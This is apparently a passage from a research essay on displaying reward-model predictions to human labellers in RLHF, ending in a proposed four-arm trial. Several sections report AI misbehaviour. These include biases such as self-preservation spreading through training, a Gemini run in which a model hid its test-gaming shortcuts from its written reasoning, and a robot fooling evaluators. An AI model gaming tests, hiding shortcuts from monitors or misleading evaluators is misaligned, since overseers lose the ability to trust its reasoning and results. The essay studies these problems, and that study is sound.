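In their main experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a request contained "can you", it gave a good answer that included the word "AI" about half the time and a poor answer without the word otherwise. GPT-4.1, in place of human labellers, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the best and worst answers to each request became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer contained "AI" in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. When people did the ranking, the figures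 were 36% and 1.3%.

The judges did not favour the word "AI" itself. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained it, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time. But a preference comparison doesn't record why an answer won, so the reward model learned to favour the word along with the quality the judges preferred. It scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 77% of these pairs. After reinforcement learning, the word appeared in nearly 100% of the language model's answers, up from 19%.

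By selecting the highest-scoring answers, Hahm and colleagues also increased the frequency of nine more worrying biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola, and self-preservation. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 11% to 33%. The share didn't increase when the two kinds of answer were about equally good. Once biased pairs made up 5% of an ordinary preference dataset, their effect was comparable to that of the original biased dataset.

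The researchers built the link between bias and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether it arises in normal training. Their remedies only partly worked. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons suppressed the bias by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Using two specialised reward models limited the share of answers containing "AI" to 59% and 67%, but also reduced quality.

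The usual kind of display probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. A labeller comparing a good answer that has the word with a poor one that doesn't would see a confident prediction for the good answer and rightly agree. Matched pairs of nearly identical answers, only one of which has the word, would be more useful. The reward model scored answers with the word 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, a difference that corresponds to a 65% prediction. A labeller who saw "65% likely to prefer A" beside such a pair might well ask why the prediction wasn't closer to 50%.

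A display written by the model could add to the bias. Suppose the model's best answers happen to come with a flattering summary, such as "you value precision and depth". Labellers would choose those answers for their quality, but training that rewarded the whole output would also make the flattering summaries more common.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when training grades what a model writes about its own behaviour. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts here are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

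According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

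If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Openly mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany shortcuts, not to a count of them, but it does show how much what a model says about its shortcuts can differ from what it does.

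In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the model's talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any model Google released.

Grading a display could have the same result. If labellers mark down a summary listing flattery among the model's values, training can remove the statement, the flattery or both. Removing the statement may take a much smaller change than removing the flattery. Models may also get better at adjusting what they display. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their written reasoning.

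The parallel is loose in several ways. Models use written reasoning to work out their answers, so changing it can also change what they do. A summary written afterwards needn't affect the answers, so it might be even easier to change on its own. The penalty at Google also targeted shortcuts, whereas labellers might dislike a summary because it is badly written, and correcting that would do no harm. The example is weak evidence about a number computed directly from a reward model's scores, because no model chooses how to word it.

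### Checks on a display

The most direct check is whether the display predicts what the learner does in cases that weren't used to produce it. If a summary ranks brevity above detail in a chatbot's values, someone who has read only the summary should be able to predict which of two new answers the chatbot will favour. Plunkett and colleagues' method allows a more exact check, in which a developer estimates from the model's choices how much weight it gives each consideration and compares the results with the weights it reports.

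The test also needs a baseline, because a summary such as "prefers accurate answers" would predict most reward models' choices fairly well without revealing anything specific to the one in use. For this reason, Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models' reports with those of the original models. A developer could similarly check whether a reward model's own summary predicts its choices better than a different reward model's summary does. The test cases should include answers that the trained chatbot writes, because of the gap between scores and behaviour.

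Displayed percentages should also be checked for calibration. If a display is well calibrated, answers given an 88% chance of winning win 88% of the time. The developer has to measure this using labels from people who haven't seen the estimates, because anchoring can make a wrong prediction come true. With 100 pairs, the measured share of wins would typically fall within about 6 percentage points of the true share, and with 1,000 pairs, within about 2.

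Good calibration overall can hide large errors. Suppose a display shows 80% for every pair, and the predicted answer wins 90% of the time for coding questions but 40% of the time for poems. If four-fifths of the pairs are about coding and the rest are about poems, the predicted answer wins 80% of the time overall, so the display looks perfectly calibrated even though its predictions for poems are worse than chance. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately for each kind of request. A display that shows 50% for every pair, with the answers in random order, is also perfectly calibrated but tells labellers nothing about which answer is better, so developers should check that the predictions vary too.

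Producing the display outside the trained model removes the easiest way for training to shape it. Ordinary software can turn a reward model's scores into percentages, and a separate language model that is never rewarded for labellers' reactions can write the summary. This doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the scores themselves may be biased. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, a language model's answers had already biased the reward model, so even a faithful display of its scores would have included the bias.

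Developers will still want to know whether labellers find a display clear, but they should store those ratings separately and use them only to redesign the interface. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for similar caution with written reasoning. They warn that the ability to monitor this reasoning may be fragile and recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect that ability. Google cites its own training run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

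This doesn't rule out training a model to describe itself more accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did. They rewarded reports for matching weights they had set themselves, so a pleasant but false report would have gained nothing. But with an ordinary chatbot, a developer would have to estimate the weights from its choices, and the training would be only as good as those estimates.

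## How to build a display into feedback collection and test it

Even an accurate display can do harm if shown at the wrong time. The evidence so far suggests showing people the estimate before they choose what to teach, but not before they judge an answer. Nobody has tested this on people labelling a language model's answers, so a company that wants to adopt it would need to run its own trial.

### What a display could change at each stage

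People who write model answers could look at the chatbot's answers to a few varied questions, then write answers on whatever it handles worst. To stop them copying its wording, the software can hide the chatbot's draft for the chosen question until they finish their own.

Choosing which prompts to label is probably the best place for a display, because nobody is expressing a preference yet. Software can do part of the choosing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI improved its reward models over eight rounds. In each round, the company checked the current reward model against human labels and fetched new pairs similar to the labeled ones, fetching more for pairs the model predicted less well. It fetched eight similar pairs if the model gave the human's choice a probability of 50% or less, four at 60%, and one at 95%.

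Labellers could also write new prompts to expose faults that the existing pairs don't reveal. Like the teachers who saw test results and carried on as before, they may need a rule for what to do next, such as "write a request where you expect the model to prefer the worse answer". But if labellers only write prompts to find mistakes, the data will contain few ordinary requests, and the reward model may get worse at those. Reserving half the prompts for a random sample of real requests would limit this.

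When people compare outputs, a display might prevent a careless click, but it can also anchor the answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested a safer kind of help. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

- When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points.
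- When they also saw AI-written notes on what a good answer would need, it rose by 1.1.
- When they also followed a detailed checking procedure, with search engines and AI tools, it rose by 3.2.

Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before this labelling, so the notes alone may have made little difference. The gain of 3.2 is much harder to attribute to chance. The notes and tools gave annotators things to check, not the reward model's score. DxHF, an interface Shi describes, takes a similar approach. It splits two answers into separate claims and links matching ones, without saying which answer is better.

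Critiques can record why a labeller preferred an answer, which a click can't. A display could show the reason the system has inferred, such as "you preferred B because it is shorter", and the labeller could reply that B had the better rhyme. But a plausible reason is easy to accept, so labellers should give their own before they see the system's.

A display could also help people revise the written guidelines that labellers follow. In *CALICO* (2026), a system for labelling text according to a written codebook, experts comment in their own words on labels drafted by a language model. The software turns their comments into general rules, proposes new instructions for the model with the changes marked, and saves only the changes that the experts approve. A bad rule does more damage than a single wrong label because it can affect thousands of later labels. Numbering the versions of the instructions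 at least lets a developer find those labels.

Finally, a display can help people decide when to stop. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have focused more on how systems learn from feedback than on whether people can tell if their feedback improved the system. Samples of the chatbot's behaviour before and after an update would help people judge this. The developer also needs a measure that the display can't influence, such as accuracy on blind labels. With 1,000 blind labels and an accuracy of about 75%, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, so one such test couldn't detect a one-point gain from the latest round.

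### What to show, and when

Showing labellers the estimate before they judge can save time, but it leaves the developer without an independent answer. Blind-first labelling preserves one by having the software lock the labeller's answer before showing the estimate. The labeller can then add a revised answer and a reason but can't delete the first answer. This takes extra time. The estimate can also still feel like a grade, so the developer shouldn't use agreement with it to decide which labellers to keep.

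The display could show a score, such as a predicted percentage, or samples of the chatbot's behaviour. A score takes a second to read and suits a comparison the labeller has already made. Samples take longer to read, but they show what the chatbot will write and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. They are therefore better for choosing prompts and deciding when to stop, provided they cover varied requests.

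If people see only the system's uncertainty, they can't copy the answer it prefers. A message such as "the model is unsure whether length matters here" draws labellers' attention to length without suggesting which answer is better. But an uncertainty display rarely reveals mistakes the system is confident about, and the same is true of questions a learner chooses to ask. A developer could show only uncertainty while people label and the full estimate when they choose new prompts.

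Showing the estimate only when it disagrees with the labeller's blind answer can make the labels worse. Suppose the labeller's first answer matches their considered view for 90% of pairs, the reward model's prediction matches it for 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 pairs, they will disagree on 300, and the labeller will be right in about 225 of those. If labellers switch to the model's answer in half of these cases, regardless of who is right, the number of correct labels will fall from 900 to about 825. In this example, the display improves the labels only if labellers are more than three times as likely to switch when they are wrong as when they are right.

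In this example, the labeller and the model also make the same mistake on 25 pairs, and a display limited to disagreements would never show these. It would be better to send the pairs they disagree on, along with a random sample of the pairs they agree on, to a second labeller who has seen neither the first labeller's answer nor the model's prediction.

### Preference summaries that people can correct

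People can correct a sentence such as "prefers short poems" more easily than a score, but the correction matters only if it changes what the system predicts.

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one language model writes a short summary of a user from their past conversations, and a reward model reads the summary before predicting which answer the user will prefer. The reward model's accuracy was 11% to 77% better than that of a standard Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Some of the test data made this comparison easy to win, such as a dataset in which half of the users preferred talking about dogs and half about cats.

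Training rewards the summary writer when the reward model predicts the user's choice correctly, not when the user likes the summary. This removes one incentive to flatter, but only if users choose before they read the summary. Otherwise, a persuasive summary could earn a reward by changing the choice. Nam and colleagues argue that short summaries are easier to review and edit, but they report accuracy for summaries the model wrote, not for ones users had corrected.

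Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested corrections. They had a language model list reasons for choosing one option over another and group the reasons into ten preferences, such as a taste for emotional depth in films. In one study, about 450 people each chose between responses to moral dilemmas 20 times. In the other, about 450 different people each chose between films 20 times. One group in each study only made choices. The other two also saw three statements about what each choice suggested, for instance that they "love" emotionally deep films. One of these groups could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale.

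| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep or remove each statement** | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| **Change its strength** | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The table shows how many percentage points the corrections added to accuracy in predicting people's other choices, compared with a model that used the same preferences but ignored the corrections. Three of the four results are modest improvements. Limiting the model to the ten named preferences made a larger difference. It added 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films over a model limited to ten random combinations of features, and it didn't require showing people anything.

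Corrections helped less as the model had more choices to learn from, so an editable summary may be most useful to someone who has just started using an assistant. In the film study, people who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the summary that included their corrections, even though the corrections hadn't improved its predictions.

These results may overstate the benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the model on choices people made in the same sessions in which they read and approved statements about themselves. Someone who has just agreed that they love emotional films may pick another one to be consistent. The paper says the statements appeared after each choice but also beneath the options, so it isn't entirely clear that people always chose before seeing the statement. Each statement also interpreted a single choice, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would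 correct a summary of everything the system had learned.

Even a correct summary can go out of date. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked 530 people to reread what they had written for an earlier study about how an AI should behave. When invited to update it, 248 (47%) made changes. Some of these edits may have changed only the wording, but they suggest that a system should ask people to review their summaries from time to time.

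### How the learner should treat feedback given under a display

A correction is evidence about what someone wants, but it can be wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for this by choosing the preference weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

$L$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the person's choices, and $\bar\theta$ holds the weights that their corrections imply. $\lambda$ sets how strongly extreme weights are penalized, and $\mu$ sets how much the corrections count. The corrections have no effect at $\mu = 0$ and override the choices at very high values. During the dilemma experiment $\mu$ was 2, but in later analysis values between 0.01 and 1 usually predicted choices better, so the live system had relied too heavily on the corrections.

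The learner also needs to account for what people believed when they gave their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had succeeded when it was only in front of the ball, and their positive feedback trained the robot to put its hand there.

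Lang and Forré propose crediting the praise to what the evaluators thought they saw. Suppose $f_{\text{believed}}$ lists the features that the person believes the behaviour has, $f_{\text{true}}$ lists the features it actually has, and $R$ holds the value the person places on each. Then

$$\text{feedback} = R \cdot f_{\text{believed}}, \qquad \text{value} = R \cdot f_{\text{true}}$$

The learner first finds the $R$ that explains the feedback, then uses it to score what really happened. If the person gives 1 point for a grasp they mistakenly believed they saw, the learner assigns 1 point to grasping and 0 to this attempt. The work is theoretical, and the hardest part in practice would be finding out what people believed.

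The same reasoning can apply to a display. A labeller who sees "88% likely to prefer A" may assume that somebody has already checked A's facts. If they choose A, that is evidence that they value accuracy, but not that A is accurate. A display can also make someone more likely to choose A without changing what they believe about it, so the learner needs a separate term for that effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let an answer's score depend on the labeller's state, such as stress, and point out that an ordinary reward model learns a mixture of the preferences people express in different states. A developer can use the same method with what was on the screen in place of the labeller's state. This gives the earlier anchoring model, in which the log-odds of choosing A equal the true score difference plus $k$ times the displayed difference. The second term is zero for blind labels. Suppose 60%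 of people choose A blind, and 70% do when the display gives A an 80% chance. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of blind and non-blind labels would learn 65%, which overstates the blind preference. Fitting the anchoring model gives $k = 0.32$ and recovers the 60%.

This calculation needs blind labels or displays that vary at random. If everyone always sees an accurate estimate, the learner can't tell a strong preference from a weak one that the display has exaggerated. Lang and Forré describe a similar limit with computer code. If evaluators never notice a security flaw in the examples, their feedback can't show how much they object to such flaws. In their example, adding a single program in which the evaluator notices the flaw solves the problem.

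The software has to record exactly what each person saw, when it appeared, and which version of the reward model and guidelines was in use. It should also keep both answers when someone changes their answer. A developer can then test whether the revised answers predict other people's blind labels better than the first answers do, and weight the two sets accordingly.

Blind labels can also be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a real opinion. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Asking for some blind labels twice would help measure this problem. If people give the same answer both times in 80% of cases and their errors are random, even a perfect reward model could predict only about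 89% of the labels.

### A trial with four arms

The trial would randomly assign labellers to one of four groups, or arms:

- **No display.** Labellers see only the request and the two answers.
- **Display after the label.** The software locks the blind answer, shows the reward model's prediction, and lets the labeller add a revised answer.
- **Display before the label.** The prediction appears with the answers.
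- **Altered display.** The prediction also appears before the label, but the software has randomly shifted it up or down.

Shifting the score difference by 1 would turn a prediction of 73% into 88% or 50%, depending on the direction. Researchers can estimate a person's $k$ by comparing how often that person chooses A after upward and downward shifts. They should warn everyone who sees a display that it may be wrong, explain the alteration afterwards, and avoid training any released model on labels from this arm. They should also ask participants beforehand about their attitudes to AI, because sceptics in the study by Beck and colleagues changed more of the AI's errors but also more of its correct figures.

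A display shown after the label might mainly change what labellers ask about next, and a trial that used only assigned pairs would miss this. In every arm, labellers should therefore write their own request after every four assigned pairs and judge the chatbot's answers to it. Each labeller's 50 labels would then include 40 on assigned pairs and ten on their own requests. All arms should use the same assigned pairs, so that no arm gets easier ones by chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this when they trained people to compare driving routes, and when they had to exclude someone, a replacement judged the same pairs.

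The main outcome is how accurately a reward model trained on each arm's labels predicts held-out blind labels, with each arm given the same number of hours of human work. All four reward models should start from the same existing reward model, since a few thousand labels are probably too few to train a good one from scratch. The held-out labels should come from people who have never seen a display, because the effects of seeing one may persist.

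For a personal assistant, the test labels have to come from the same person who gives the feedback. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization (2025)* offers a simple method. Its 28 volunteers each made 30 comparisons. The system learned from the first 15, and the researchers tested it on the last 15 without telling the volunteers about the split.

Counting hours matters because displays take time to read. If a display raises the time per label from 60 seconds to 75, 100 hours of work produce 4,800 labels instead of 6,000. The slower labels can still be worthwhile if they are more accurate. When the reward model gives each answer an even chance of winning, a label that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits of information and one that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19, or 59% more. This advantage assumes that mistakes are independent, which they won't be if the display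 leads labelers to make the same ones.

### How many people it needs

Suppose researchers also want to compare the accuracy of the labels themselves, using the majority verdict of a separate blind panel as the right answer. They want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level. If every label were independent, each arm would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.75\times0.25)}{(0.75-0.70)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

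But labels from the same person aren't independent, since a careless labeller tends to be careless throughout. If each person gives 50 labels and the correlation between the accuracy of any two of them is 0.05, the required number of labels rises by a factor called the design effect:

$$1 + (50-1)\times 0.05 = 3.45$$

Each arm then needs about 4,300 labels from about 87 people. The whole trial would take 348 people and, at a minute per label, about 290 hours of labelling. A company that buys labels every week could easily run it.

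Using more people, each giving fewer labels, reduces the total number of labels needed. At 20 labels per person, each arm would need about 2,400 labels from 122 people. At 200 labels per person, each arm would need about 13,700 labels from 69 people. If researchers compare each of the other three arms with the no-display arm and apply a standard correction for three comparisons, they need about 115 people per arm at 50 labels each.

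Rankings can make a trial look larger than it is. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, according to Shi. A ranking of nine produces 36 comparisons, but they all come from one reading of the answers, so researchers shouldn't treat them as 36 independent labels.

This sample size applies to label accuracy and doesn't guarantee a clear result for the main outcome, because each arm produces only one reward model. Researchers could estimate how much that model's accuracy depends on who was in the arm by repeatedly drawing people from the arm at random with replacement, retraining the model on their labels, and testing it each time.

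### Which results would favour which design

| Result | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| The arm with the display after the label has the highest accuracy per hour, and the altered display changes many answers | Blind-first labelling |
| The arm with the display before the label has the highest accuracy per hour, even where the original reward model was wrong, and the altered display changes few answers | Showing the estimate before people judge |
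| Displays help only through the requests that labellers write themselves | Showing the estimate when people choose prompts, and keeping comparisons blind |
| No display arm clearly beats blind labelling per hour | No display, with the money spent on more blind labels |

Showing raters the estimate before they label a pair can make the new reward model worse on the pairs the original model got wrong, and overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose the original model was right about 80% of the held-out pairs. If the display raises the new model's accuracy on those pairs by 3 points and lowers it by 8 points on the rest, overall accuracy still rises by 0.8 points. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs the original model got right and those it got wrong.

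A single round of labelling also can't show whether anchoring builds up as the reward model learns from labels that its own predictions have influenced. To test that, researchers would have to retrain each arm's reward model after every round and show its new predictions in the next. Three rounds would take about 870 hours of labelling. If showing predictions before labelling worked best in the first round but no longer did by the third, a company that stopped after one round would have chosen the wrong design.
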